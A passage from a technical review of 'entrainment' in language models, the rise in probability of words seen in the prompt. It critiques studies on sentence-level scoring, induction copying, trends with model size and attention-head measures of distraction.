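Opinion questions have no correct answer, so Liu and Chu measured consistency instead, meaning the share of questions on which the model takes the same side with and without the context. To classify a response, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and checked whether the response's vector was closer to that of the supporting statement or the opposing one. The averages over the six models are:

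| Model's opinion without context | After a supporting statement | After an opposing statement | After its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 82.1% | 73.4% | 94.4% |
| Opposes | 54.9% | 63.6% | 79.1% |

In both rows, consistency is nearly 9 points lower when the context disagrees with the model than when it agrees. This gap is a fairer estimate of the stated opinion's influence than the distance from 100%, because both contexts put a statement before the question and differ mainly in which side it takes.

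The rest of the inconsistency needs another explanation. When the model and the context both opposed a position, 36% of the model's opinions still changed sides, even though nothing in the context argued for the change. Some of these changes may come from the classification, which assigns a side to every response, even evasive ones. Statements for and against the same policy share many words, so their vectors may be close together, and a small change in phrasing could move a response to the other side. If most responses fall on the supporting side, borderline responses that happened to be classified as opposing would also be the most likely to switch.

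Liu and Chu call the effect of instruction tuning on consistency mixed, because average consistency rose in Llama and Mistral but fell in Gemma. Gemma's decline comes entirely from the two conditions in which the context was its own answer. With the survey statements as context, the tuned Gemma was more consistent than the base version in all four combinations. The tuned Gemma also did badly on factual questions after seeing its own answer, so it seems to handle that kind of prompt particularly badly.

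### The words that teacher forcing supplies

Unlike Zheng and Shi's queries, Liu and Chu's full questions don't repeat the phrase that came before the distractor in the context. That should limit induction copying, but teacher forcing reintroduces the phrase.

Suppose the context and the scored response are both "Tokyo is part of France." At the first position in the response, the model has seen only the context and the question. By the fifth, it has also been given "Tokyo is part of", the same words that came before "France" in the context, so an induction head can find the earlier passage and promote "France". Under Olsson and colleagues' definition, such a head can match several recent tokens, not only the last one. The no-context run has the same opening words in the response but no earlier passage to copy from, so subtracting it leaves the whole effect of copying in the score.

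Entrainment is supposed to occur without a repeated beginning, so only the first token of the response tests it cleanly. That token makes up one sixth of the average in this example. Every later token could become more likely because of entrainment, induction copying or both.

Earlier studies of repetition suggest copying could be a large part of it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. This is nearly the same as Liu and Chu's comparison, but without a question between the two sentences. In a 750-million-parameter transformer, a single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even when the sentences were made of random words. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the shared preceding words, which let the model copy the next one.

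Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, studied which preceding words matter. They repeated random sentences up to 20 times, keeping a few tokens fixed and replacing the rest each time. When two neighbouring tokens stayed fixed, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated the pair, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance between them. Keeping four tokens fixed instead of two strengthened the effect, since each token gained from all the fixed ones before it. In a teacher-forced sentence, every token is fixed, so later tokens receive more support. But Liu and Chu's prompts contain the sentence only once, so the effect should be weaker than after many repetitions.

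The prompts are also short, which favours copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences repeated once, where copying is the only way to predict the second half. Ordinary transformers did worse as the distance between the two copies grew. In Liu and Chu's factual prompts, only a short question separates the two copies.

Researchers who study priming in language models treat exact repetition as a special case for much the same reason. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) measures how much more likely a sentence becomes after another with the same grammatical structure. It uses the score for two identical sentences as a ceiling, because language models are known to repeat sentences. Liu and Chu's measure of entrainment covers only identical sentences.

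Besides induction copying, the score can include a gain shared by sentences that weren't in the prompt. In the tests on opinion items, a response that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question still gained roughly 0.4 to 1.0 per token, depending on the model's size. The context sentence gained 3.35 to 3.91 in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, so up to about 30% of its gain could be this shared rise. The rest depends on the sentence having appeared in the prompt, but that doesn't distinguish entrainment from copying, since both depend on it.

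### Where the proof sketch falls short

Liu and Chu sketch a proof that sentence-level entrainment follows from token-level entrainment. They start from their hypothesis that every token in the context gains log-probability on average. A response that repeats the context contains only such tokens, so its mean gain across tokens should also be positive.

The averaging is sound, but the hypothesis has to hold at every position in the response, and the token-level experiments tested it only at the first. One can treat the words already supplied as part of the query, so that "France" follows the query "Which country is Tokyo in? Tokyo is part of". This query is very unusual because it ends with the same words that precede "France" in the context. The average effect over ordinary pairs of context and query could be positive even if the effect for queries like this one is negative.

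In practice, nobody would expect it to be negative, because induction copying pushes it up. But then the conclusion is true because of induction copying, which the proof doesn't mention. A model with ordinary induction heads but no entrainment in Niu and colleagues' sense would also get a positive sentence score, so the score can't confirm that the token-level effect extends to sentences.

### Scoring the first token separately

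The remedy begins with splitting the sum. If Δ_i is the log-probability shift at position i, then

S = (1/L) · Δ_1 + (1/L) · Σ_{i≥2} Δ_i

An experimenter can report Δ_1 and the average of the later shifts separately. For example, two models could both have a sentence score of 2.0 on a six-token sentence. In the first model, every token gains 2.0. In the second, the first token gains nothing and the other five gain 2.4 each. Only the first model shows a pull before the response has repeated anything.

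Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, split a sentence score in this way. They compared sentences such as "The baker gave the lady the ball" and "The baker gave the ball to the lady", each after an example of one structure or the other. The two sentences are identical until the second noun, so the words before it can't show which structure the model expects. Yet those words supplied roughly half of the sentence score. When Jumelet and colleagues recalculated the score from the point where the sentences diverge, a puzzling negative correlation between the scores for the two structures weakened from −0.76 to −0.52 in the chat version of Llama-2.

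They also found that when the two sentences shared a noun, the gain appeared only at that noun, but when the sentences shared a verb, the nouns after it gained too. A sentence average doesn't show whether a gain is on one word or spread over several.

The first token has some drawbacks as a test of entrainment. It is often a word like "The", which is a likely opening with or without the context. If it is the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo", it already appears in the query and so in the baseline. The context sentences should therefore begin with a distinctive word that the query doesn't contain. In a chat format, similar markers come before the user's text and the response, so an induction head might have something to match even at the first position.

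Words that span several tokens complicate the measurement further. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads that copy whole words, working in parallel with those that copy single tokens. If the first word is "Abuja", the shift for "Abu" is the clean measurement. Supplying "Abu" makes the rest of the word more likely, so the remaining tokens belong with the later tokens or in a separate group.

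### Changing the order of the words

Measuring only the first token leaves out most of the sentence. Researchers can test how much of the gain on later tokens depends on repeated sequences by reordering the words in the context.

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) did this with lists of nouns. A short story introduced a list of ten nouns, continued for a sentence or so and then presented a second list, which had the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in another order, or new nouns. Armeni and colleagues measured the surprisal (negative log-probability) of every noun except the first in each list. In GPT-2, the median surprisal of the second list, as a percentage of the first, was 2% for the identical list, 58% for the reordered list and 96% for new nouns.

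So of the 94-point difference between new and identical lists, 38 points come from having seen the nouns and the other 56 from having seen them in that order. Not all of the 38 points reflect entrainment as an error, because a character in the story "read the list again", and any competent reader would have expected the same nouns.

Liu and Chu's prompts contain no such announcement, which makes them well suited to the same comparison. Let M(s | c) be the mean log-probability per token of a sentence s as the response after context c, with the query kept the same. The experimenter scores s after three contexts, namely s itself, its words in reverse order, and an equally long sentence with other words, also reversed:

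effect of the words = M(s | s reversed) − M(s | other words reversed)

effect of their order = M(s | s) − M(s | s reversed)

Reversing a sentence, as in "France of part is Tokyo", is better than shuffling it because every word then comes before all the words that originally preceded it. This removes the help from distant words that Yan and colleagues found, as well as the help from neighbours. Reversing the control sentence too makes both contexts in the first comparison equally ungrammatical. But the second comparison sets a normal sentence against a reversed one, and a model may well make less use of text that looks like nonsense. Part of the apparent effect of order would then be an effect of grammar. Repeating the test with lists of unrelated nouns, which are no less grammatical backwards, would show how large that part is.

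## Whether entrainment grows or shrinks with model size

Three studies compare entrainment across models of different sizes, measured in parameters (the values a model learns in training). Their results seem to disagree. Niu and colleagues found no difference. Kukreja and colleagues found that entrainment shrinks with size for some kinds of context and grows for others. Liu and Chu, who scored whole sentences, found that it generally declined with size but rose slightly when the sentence was false.

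### The finding of no difference

Niu and colleagues didn't test any model larger than 13 billion parameters, for lack of resources. They report no differences in findings between smaller and larger models, and give GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2-13B as examples. This means that distractors rose in every model, not that they rose by the same amount. GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-13B also differ in much besides size. The two Llama-2 models make a cleaner comparison:

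| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of a related distractor | +4.10 | +3.63 |
| Shift of an irrelevant distractor | +3.05 | +3.84 |
| Shift of a random word | +1.89 | +3.91 |
| Margin lost to a random word | 4.07 | 5.01 |
| Margin that remains with a random word | 7.04 | 5.87 |

As model size increases, the shift falls for related contexts and rises for the other two, the same pattern Kukreja and colleagues later found. But part of the difference for random words may come from a change in all tokens' logits, since the correct token's logit also fell further in the 7B model. The loss of margin, which excludes such shared changes, is only 23% larger in the 13B model.

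### Fitting a power law

Kukreja and colleagues tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion. They fitted the distractor's average shift E to the number of parameters N with a power law:

E(N) = a · N^b

Taking logarithms gives log E = log a + b · log N, a straight line, so ordinary linear regression can estimate its slope b. Doubling model size multiplies the shift by 2^b, so an exponent of −0.33 means the shift shrinks by 20% with each doubling, and an exponent of +0.217 means it grows by 16%.

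| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111M to 13B | Exponent b | Pythia, 410M to 12B | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-subject false | 9.69 to 2.30 | −0.330 | 4.85 to 2.06 | −0.258 |
| Related | 7.06 to 3.90 | −0.135 | 4.78 to 3.69 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 to 4.61 | +0.091 | 2.09 to 2.72 | +0.078 |
| Random | 0.82 to 1.97 | +0.217 | 1.68 to 2.78 | +0.156 |

The signs are the same in both families, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is at least 0.84 in all eight fits. Kukreja and colleagues count a fit as strong evidence if R² exceeds 0.8 and p is below 0.01. Only the fit for related contexts in Pythia misses this standard, with a p-value of 0.0107. These figures come from the preprint. According to its abstract, the version published in July 2026 extends the Pythia range down to 14 million parameters and still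 finds opposite trends.

The two regressions use seven and six data points, and both model families date from 2023. Each point is an average over many prompts, out of about 4.3 million in the whole dataset, so it should be precise. But with so few model sizes, a high R² is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, however many prompts are used.

In Cerebras-GPT, the shift for random words is almost level in the three smallest models (0.82, 0.89 and 0.87). It climbs to 1.76 at 2.7 billion parameters, then levels off at 1.93 and 1.97 in the two largest. For false contexts, nearly all of the fall happens by 2.7 billion parameters. Between that model and the largest, the power-law exponent implies a further fall of 40%, but the shift falls only 7%, from 2.46 to 2.30. The Pythia figures follow a power law more closely, especially for false contexts, where R² is 0.998. Extrapolating the Cerebras-GPT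 curves to models much larger than 13 billion parameters would be risky.

Training length also increases with model size in the Cerebras-GPT series. Cerebras trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model's training text was more than 100 times as long as the smallest one's. The Pythia models all had the same amount of training text. Their exponents are 14% to 34% closer to zero, which could mean that part of the trend in Cerebras-GPT comes from longer training. The exponents have the same sign in both series, which suggests that size also matters on its own.

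### Are larger models worse at ignoring random words?

In Cerebras-GPT, the logit shift for random words more than doubles with model size. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens, and that the largest are twice as prone to copying arbitrary ones. But a model produces the random word only if that word's logit is the highest, and the correct token's lead also changes with size, so the shift alone doesn't show how much more often larger models copy.

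| Cerebras-GPT model | Shift of the random word | Margin without context | Margin with the random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | +0.82 | 6.27 | 5.54 |
| 256M | +0.89 | 6.70 | 5.85 |
| 590M | +0.87 | 8.18 | 7.33 |
| 1.3B | +1.28 | 9.41 | 8.24 |
| 2.7B | +1.76 | 9.61 | 7.83 |
| 6.7B | +1.93 | 10.75 | 8.55 |
| 13B | +1.97 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

Larger models respond more strongly to the random word in the prompt, but they are less likely to answer with it. With the word in the prompt, the margin grows from 5.54 in the smallest model to 8.24 in the largest. Going by these averages, the correct token is about 250 times as probable as the random word in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as probable in the largest. The largest model's margin with the random word in the prompt is even wider than the smallest model's margin without any context.

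Still, the claim has some support. The random word reduces the margin by 12% in the smallest model and by 21% in the largest. From 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, the margin without context grows by 1.01, but the margin with the random word is the same at both sizes, so the word's stronger pull cancels the larger model's entire gain. In the Llama-2 pair, the larger model ends up closer to making the error, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

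Pythia is closer to the favourable result. With a random word in the prompt, the difference between the two tokens' printed logits grows from 7.47 in the smallest model to 8.95 in the largest, though not at every step.

Calling the larger shift "worse" also assumes the ideal shift is zero, but words tend to recur in real text. Larger models generally predict text better, and they may also have learned this pattern better. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model, which raises a random word's logit by only 0.82, may underweight recurrence. Running the calibration test described earlier at each size would show whether the error grows or shrinks with model size.

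### The final margin in the other contexts

For the other three kinds of context, the remaining margin is also larger in the biggest Cerebras-GPT model than in the smallest. It rises from −4.09 to 4.37 after a related context and from −5.53 to 1.03 after a false answer to the query. In both cases, the smallest model scores the distractor higher on average, while the largest scores the correct token higher. After an irrelevant context, the margin rises from 3.33 to 5.96.

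For related contexts, the margin rises at every step, through −4.09, −2.59, −1.19, 1.00, 2.98, 3.89 and 4.37. The published exponents for these margins give a different impression. Kukreja and colleagues report an exponent of +0.082 for related contexts, with an R² of 0.055, which would mean practically no trend.

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so a power law can't describe a quantity that changes sign. Dropping the minus signs before fitting reproduces the published exponent and the −0.586 reported for false contexts. A margin of −4.09 then counts as almost equal to one of +4.37, although the first is a strong preference for the wrong answer and the second for the right one. This error leads the paper to understate how much models improve with size. It doesn't affect the exponents for the distractor's shift, because those shifts are all positive.

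### Where the distractor starts

A shift can shrink because the context raises the token's logit less or because the logit was already higher without context. Kukreja and colleagues therefore checked the logits without context. They found that the correct token's logit grows at almost the same rate in all four sets of questions, with exponents from 0.129 to 0.134, which suggests that the sets are about equally difficult. The distractors' logits didn't scale consistently with model size (R² below 0.25, p above 0.1), so they conclude that the trends in the shift come entirely from the context.

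The printed logits for Cerebras-GPT contradict this for same-subject false contexts. From the smallest model to the largest, the distractor's average logit without context is 3.65, 4.06, 5.10, 5.97, 6.32, 7.66 and 6.19. A log-log fit of these values gives an exponent of about +0.14, an R² of about 0.83 and a p-value of about 0.004. The false answer's starting logit thus grows about as fast as the correct token's. (Applied to the distractor's shifts, the same calculation returns the published exponent of −0.330 and R² of 0.926.)

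For related contexts, the fit's R² is about 0.39, also above the stated limit, but the trend is not statistically significant. For irrelevant and random contexts, the distractor's starting logit is negative at every size, so no power law can be fitted.

These changes account for a good part of the trends in the shift:

| Cerebras-GPT, 111M to 13B | Same-subject false | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit without context | +2.54 | −0.57 |
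| Change in the logit with context | −4.86 | +0.57 |
| Change in the shift | −7.39 | +1.15 |

As models get larger, the effect of false contexts falls, and a higher starting logit accounts for about a third of that fall. The effect of random words rises, and a lower starting logit accounts for half of that rise. In Pythia, the starting logit accounts for 28% of the fall for false contexts but none of the rise for random words, because their starting logit goes up slightly. The Pythia result is therefore better evidence that the effect of a random word grows with model size.

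A change in starting logits is hard to interpret because the logits of different models have no common zero point. The margin avoids this problem and measures the improvement on false contexts more precisely. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, a false answer to the query reduces the correct token's margin by 6.50 logits. The reduction falls to 1.11 at 1.3 billion parameters and then stops improving, at 1.67, 1.23 and 1.07 in the three largest models.

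The context reduces the correct token's margin over the distractor slightly more in the 2.7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. From the smaller model to the larger, the distractor's shift drops by 2.08, but the correct token's shift drops by 2.65. The drop in the distractor's shift alone therefore doesn't show that the larger model resists misinformation better.

### What separates the falling trends from the rising ones

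Kukreja and colleagues explain the opposite signs with two abilities that both strengthen with size: copying patterns from the context, and suppressing information that conflicts with the model's knowledge, which they call semantic filtering. They suggest that filtering outweighs copying for related and false contexts, but that random words contain nothing to filter, so only the growth in copying shows.

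Another, simpler difference between the two groups of contexts is that false contexts and most of the related examples repeat the query's wording, while irrelevant sentences and random words don't. Entrainment therefore falls with model size where induction copying can make the distractor more likely, and rises where it mostly can't.

A very small model that can copy sequences but has learned few facts would have little basis for ranking "Berlin" above "Munich" after the false statement about Germany's capital. As models learn more facts, the correct answer becomes a stronger competitor to the copied one. This explanation resembles semantic filtering, but it doesn't require the model to detect that a statement is false or out of place. Rewording the false statement so that it shares no phrase with the query would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the shift still fell steeply with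 size, the declining influence of copied sequences could not be the main reason.

### The decline in whole sentences

Liu and Chu tested 20 models from four newer families (Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3), from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in size. When the context is opinion statements, Qwen3's sentence-level entrainment score falls from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. If the logarithms are natural, the context makes each token of the sentence about 50 times as probable in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 28 times as probable in the largest.

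The decline is gentle. A power law through the two endpoints would have an exponent of about −0.04, less than a third the magnitude of the exponent for related contexts in Cerebras-GPT.

The decline looks steeper after subtracting the smaller gain that unrelated sentences also get. That gain rises with size in every family, from roughly 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Subtracting these ranges from the Qwen3 scores leaves about 3.4 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest, so the gain specific to the repeated sentence shrinks by roughly a quarter to a third.

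A context also raises the score of an opinion that fits the question but isn't in the prompt. This effect grows with model size too, from 0.06 to 0.27 in Qwen3. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a context's topic and style, while smaller models rely more on its particular words. The scores fit this explanation, but the study doesn't vary topic and style separately.

With facts as context, the score falls with model size for true statements about another subject and rises slightly for false statements about the subject of the question. The first result agrees with the trend Kukreja and colleagues found for related contexts. Neither result applies to random words, which Liu and Chu didn't test. The opinion statements are the closest to an irrelevant context, because a statement about immigrant neighbours can come before a question about the importance of family. But both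 concern opinions on social questions, so they are more closely related than a fact about dolphins and a question about Germany.

### Opposite trends for false statements

The real conflict between the two studies is over false answers to the query. Liu and Chu find that entrainment rises slightly with model size, and they take this to mean that models resist repeating false statements and that smaller models resist more. Kukreja and colleagues find that entrainment falls steeply with size, with the smallest models resisting least.

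What the models know could explain both of Liu and Chu's trends without any change in the pull of the context. A larger model should give "France" a lower probability after "Tokyo is part of" and a higher one after "Paris is part of". False statements then have more room to rise and true ones less. Some invented probabilities for "France" show the effect:

| Response up to the answer | Model | Without context | With context | Log-probability shift |
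|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo is part of" | Smaller | 5% | 80% | +2.77 |
| "Tokyo is part of" | Larger | 0.5% | 60% | +4.79 |
| "Paris is part of" | Smaller | 40% | 95% | +0.87 |
| "Paris is part of" | Larger | 90% | 99% | +0.10 |

In this example, the larger model is less likely to repeat the false answer but still has the larger shift. Cerebras-GPT may not show this effect because its larger models are hardly better than its smaller ones at favoring correct answers over false ones. Without context, the correct token's logit is about 1 higher than the false token's in the six smallest models, and the gap reaches 2.10 only in the largest. The newer models were trained on far more text and probably recall the facts better.

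The two scores also cover different words. Kukreja and colleagues measure only the answer, while Liu and Chu average over the whole sentence. If, from a small model to a large one, the shift of the answer falls by 3.0 while the shifts of the other five tokens in a six-token sentence each rise by 0.7, the average rises by about 0.08. A single model family could thus show a steep fall by one measure and a slight rise by the other.

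Reporting the answer word separately, with its log-probability both with and without the context, would show which explanation is right. If the log-probability with the false context falls as models grow, larger models resist that context better, whether the shift grows or shrinks.

### Other kinds of distraction

Studies that measure distraction as a drop in performance also find that the effect of model size depends on the distracting text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with several types of distractor. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, with a marked improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical.

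*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference material containing text that resembles an instruction, and found that larger models can be less robust to it. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more inclined to follow one that isn't meant for it. This would be a misuse of context but not entrainment, because the model would be responding to the instruction's meaning and not merely to the words it contains.

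Blevins et al. (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found that larger models adapt less to the style of a conversation than smaller ones do. Liu and Chu's main result also shows a decline with size, although a model can adopt a style without repeating any particular word.

These studies use different material and measures, so their results don't settle whether entrainment grows or shrinks with model size. Qwen3 would be a good family for a direct test, since Liu and Chu already have sentence scores for it over the same range of sizes that *Lost in the Noise* covers. An experimenter could add irrelevant sentences, random words and reworded false statements to prompts, and record the log-probabilities of both the distractor and the correct token at the answer position.

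## What attention weights can and cannot show

The measures so far use only the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Attention weights come from inside the model and show which words its heads attend to, but not whether those words affect the answer. If a model puts a lot of weight on "Promotion" while answering a question about Germany, the word may not have distracted it. A word can receive a large weight and have no effect on the answer, and some heads lower the score of the word they attend to. Several studies still measure distraction roughly by attention weight.

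### From weights to shares

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query in the prompt.) The head compares the query vector q at the final position with the key vector k_j at every position j and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

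Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, transforms the sum, and writes it to the residual stream at the final position.

The simplest measure of distraction compares the share of attention weight that the final position gives to irrelevant tokens with the share it gives to relevant ones. The scores below, q·k_j / √d, are invented for one head and a shortened prompt, "Promotion capital Germany is". Many models add a start marker before the first word.

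| Token | Score | Weight | Weight without "Promotion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 3 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Promotion | 2 | 0.19 | – |
| capital | 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Germany | 2 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| is | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The irrelevant word, "Promotion", has a share of 0.19, and the relevant words, "capital" and "Germany", have a combined share of 0.26. Per token, the irrelevant word gets more, 0.19 against an average of 0.13. Leaving out the start marker and rescaling the rest raises the share of "Promotion" to 0.40. A published share is therefore hard to interpret without information about what the total includes and how long each piece of text is. The share also depends on which heads are chosen, since most don't specialise in reading the context.

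### Contextual heads

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, looked for the heads that do. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each head they computed a contextual score, the weight on the relevant document averaged over the tokens of the model's response:

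S_C = (1/|R|) Σ_{i in R} Σ_{j in C} W_ij

R is the response, C is the relevant document, and W_ij is the weight that response token i gives to prompt token j. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads scored above 0.1, and only 2 above 0.2. Zhu and colleagues call the top scorers contextual heads. The same formula gives a score for any other part of the prompt. For the highest-scoring head, the averages were:

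| Questions | Relevant document | 19 irrelevant documents together | Most-attended irrelevant document | Start of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Answered wrongly | 0.106 | 0.612 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Relevant document only | 0.555 | – | – | 0.187 |

The first two rows cover only questions the model answered correctly when given the relevant document alone, so the wrong answers aren't simply failures to read that document.

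The irrelevant documents together get more attention weight than the relevant one even when the answer is right, but there are 19 of them. When the answer is wrong, an average irrelevant document gets about 0.03, and the relevant one still gets three times as much. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the relevant document with the most-attended irrelevant one, and find that the irrelevant one gets more weight when the answer is wrong. That comparison is somewhat biased toward the irrelevant documents, because the highest of 19 varying numbers will usually exceed a single number drawn from the same range. A head that treated all 20 documents alike would therefore also appear to favour an irrelevant one.

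*Lost in the Noise* reports a similar pattern in a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant information added, the model's attention to that information was far higher when it got the answer wrong.

Both studies measure attention while the model is writing, so the attention could result from the mistake rather than cause it. A model that has begun to copy an answer from the wrong document will attend to that document to finish copying. Measuring the weights only at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid this problem.

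### Changing the weights

Zhu and colleagues went further and changed the weights. If a head gives the relevant document a total weight π, their intervention changes the total to π^τ and rescales the other weights so that all the weights still sum to 1. Values of τ below 1 increase attention to the document. With τ = 0.1, a total of 0.21 becomes 0.86.

Doing this in the top 20 contextual heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Reducing attention in the same heads lowered it to as little as 32%, close to the model's 27.6% without the relevant document. With τ = 0.3, the same change in fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the contextual heads carry information from the relevant document to the answer.

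The intervention is weaker evidence about distraction. It did better than removing every distractor from the prompt, which gave an accuracy of 84.7%. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than undoing distraction, perhaps from the model using the right document more than it normally would. The intervention also uses labels that show which document contains the answer, and a model in ordinary use doesn't have those labels.

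Zhu and colleagues therefore trained "focus directions", fixed vectors that they add to a head's query and key vectors to increase its attention to relevant text without labels. The training maximised the contextual score on prompts that contained only the relevant document. A factor α sets how much of each vector to add. The best setting, α = 0.3 in 20 heads, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, and α = 1 in the same heads lowered it to 45.8%. Averaging their figures for a milder setting, α = 0.2 in the top five heads, shows where the extra attention came from:

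| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the relevant document | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Weight on the irrelevant documents | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the start of the prompt | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 59.4% | 63.7% |

The model answered more questions correctly even though these heads put a slightly larger share of their attention on irrelevant text. An experimenter who tracked only that share would have concluded that distraction had got slightly worse.

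The benefit was small on a broader benchmark, HELMET, which covers tasks such as recall, question answering and ranking passages. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the best of four settings raised each of five models' overall average by at most 0.74 points. With 64,000 tokens, two of the five models did best with no intervention.

### A model designed to cancel attention noise

*Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a different kind of attention, in which each head computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other:

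output = (softmax₁ − λ · softmax₂) · V

V stands for the value vectors, and λ is a number the model learns. The weight that both sets give to the same irrelevant token cancels out. The conference version, *Differential Transformer* (2025), compares how much attention this model and an ordinary transformer give to an answer hidden at five different depths in a long text.

| Depth of the answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
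|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight on answer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, weight on noise | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Differential, weight on answer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Differential, weight on noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The ordinary transformer gives the irrelevant text about ten times as much attention weight as the answer. Yet when a 4,000-token text contained a single fact to retrieve, both the ordinary and the differential transformer retrieved it every time. But with six competing facts in the text and two to retrieve, accuracy was 55% for the ordinary model and 85% for the differential one. So a model can give most of its attention weight to noise and still answer correctly, at least when nothing in the noise resembles the answer.

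The two models' shares are also hard to compare because subtraction can produce negative weights. If a differential head gives one irrelevant token a weight of +0.05 and another −0.05, the weights add up to zero, but both tokens still contribute to the head's output. A share based on signed weights could therefore make a head look more selective than it is. Using absolute values would avoid this.

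A similar cancellation can happen between ordinary heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads whose outputs point in opposite directions, so that each pair acts roughly like one head with subtracted weights. When both heads attend to an irrelevant position, the effects largely cancel. Someone looking at either head alone would overestimate how much that position influences the model.

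### Heads that copy from the prompt

A stricter measure counts attention only when the model also produces the attended word. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating it. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model generates that token while the head gives its largest weight to the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this sense:

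retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens credited to head h. A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, 45% to 73% of heads scored zero and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. Switching off the top 50 heads made the models fail most retrieval tests, while switching off random heads did much less damage.

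Retrieval heads and contextual heads are mostly different. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Zhu and colleagues found that the top 20 heads of each kind had only 5 in common. A head scores high as a retrieval head when its largest weight falls on exactly the token being written, and as a contextual head when it puts weight anywhere in the right document.

The retrieval score would not work for entrainment without changes. It counts only tokens that the model generates, and a distractor's logit usually stays far below the correct token's even after rising by 4, so a head that caused the whole rise would score zero on most prompts. The score also doesn't measure whether the head made the token more likely, only whether it was attending to the token when the model generated it.

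### Weight without content

Because a head's weights must add up to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is useful to that head. Many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer instead of retrieving the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. It is more likely that the heads had failed to find the needle than that the first token had distracted the model.

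Sinks can mislead an experimenter who is measuring entrainment, because the random word usually goes at the start of the prompt. If the model runs without a start marker, a random word such as "Promotion" is the first token and may become the sink. It would then get a large weight because of its position, and any other word in that position would get about as much.

Other uninformative tokens also attract attention. *Integral Transformer* (2025) reports that ordinary transformers give their highest weights to special tokens and punctuation. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) found that in vision-language models that use retrieved text, the three most-attended context tokens were mostly function words, digits or irrelevant terms. Much of the weight on an irrelevant sentence may therefore fall on its full stop, so a test of entrainment should report the weight on the distractor itself.

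What a head passes on from a position depends on the value vector there as well as the weight. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a separate study from the one on model size, write a head's output as the sum of weight times transformed value. Multiplying that output by the column of weights that belongs to a token t gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of t, apart from a normalisation step. For a single position p, this contribution is

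c_p(t) = α_p · (transformed value at p) · u_t

where u_t is the column for t. Three invented heads with the same weight on "Promotion" can thus affect its logit in quite different ways.

| Head | Weight on "Promotion" | Change in its logit per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the word | 0.19 | +5 | +0.95 |
| Has a small value vector there | 0.19 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| Suppresses the word | 0.19 | −5 | −0.95 |

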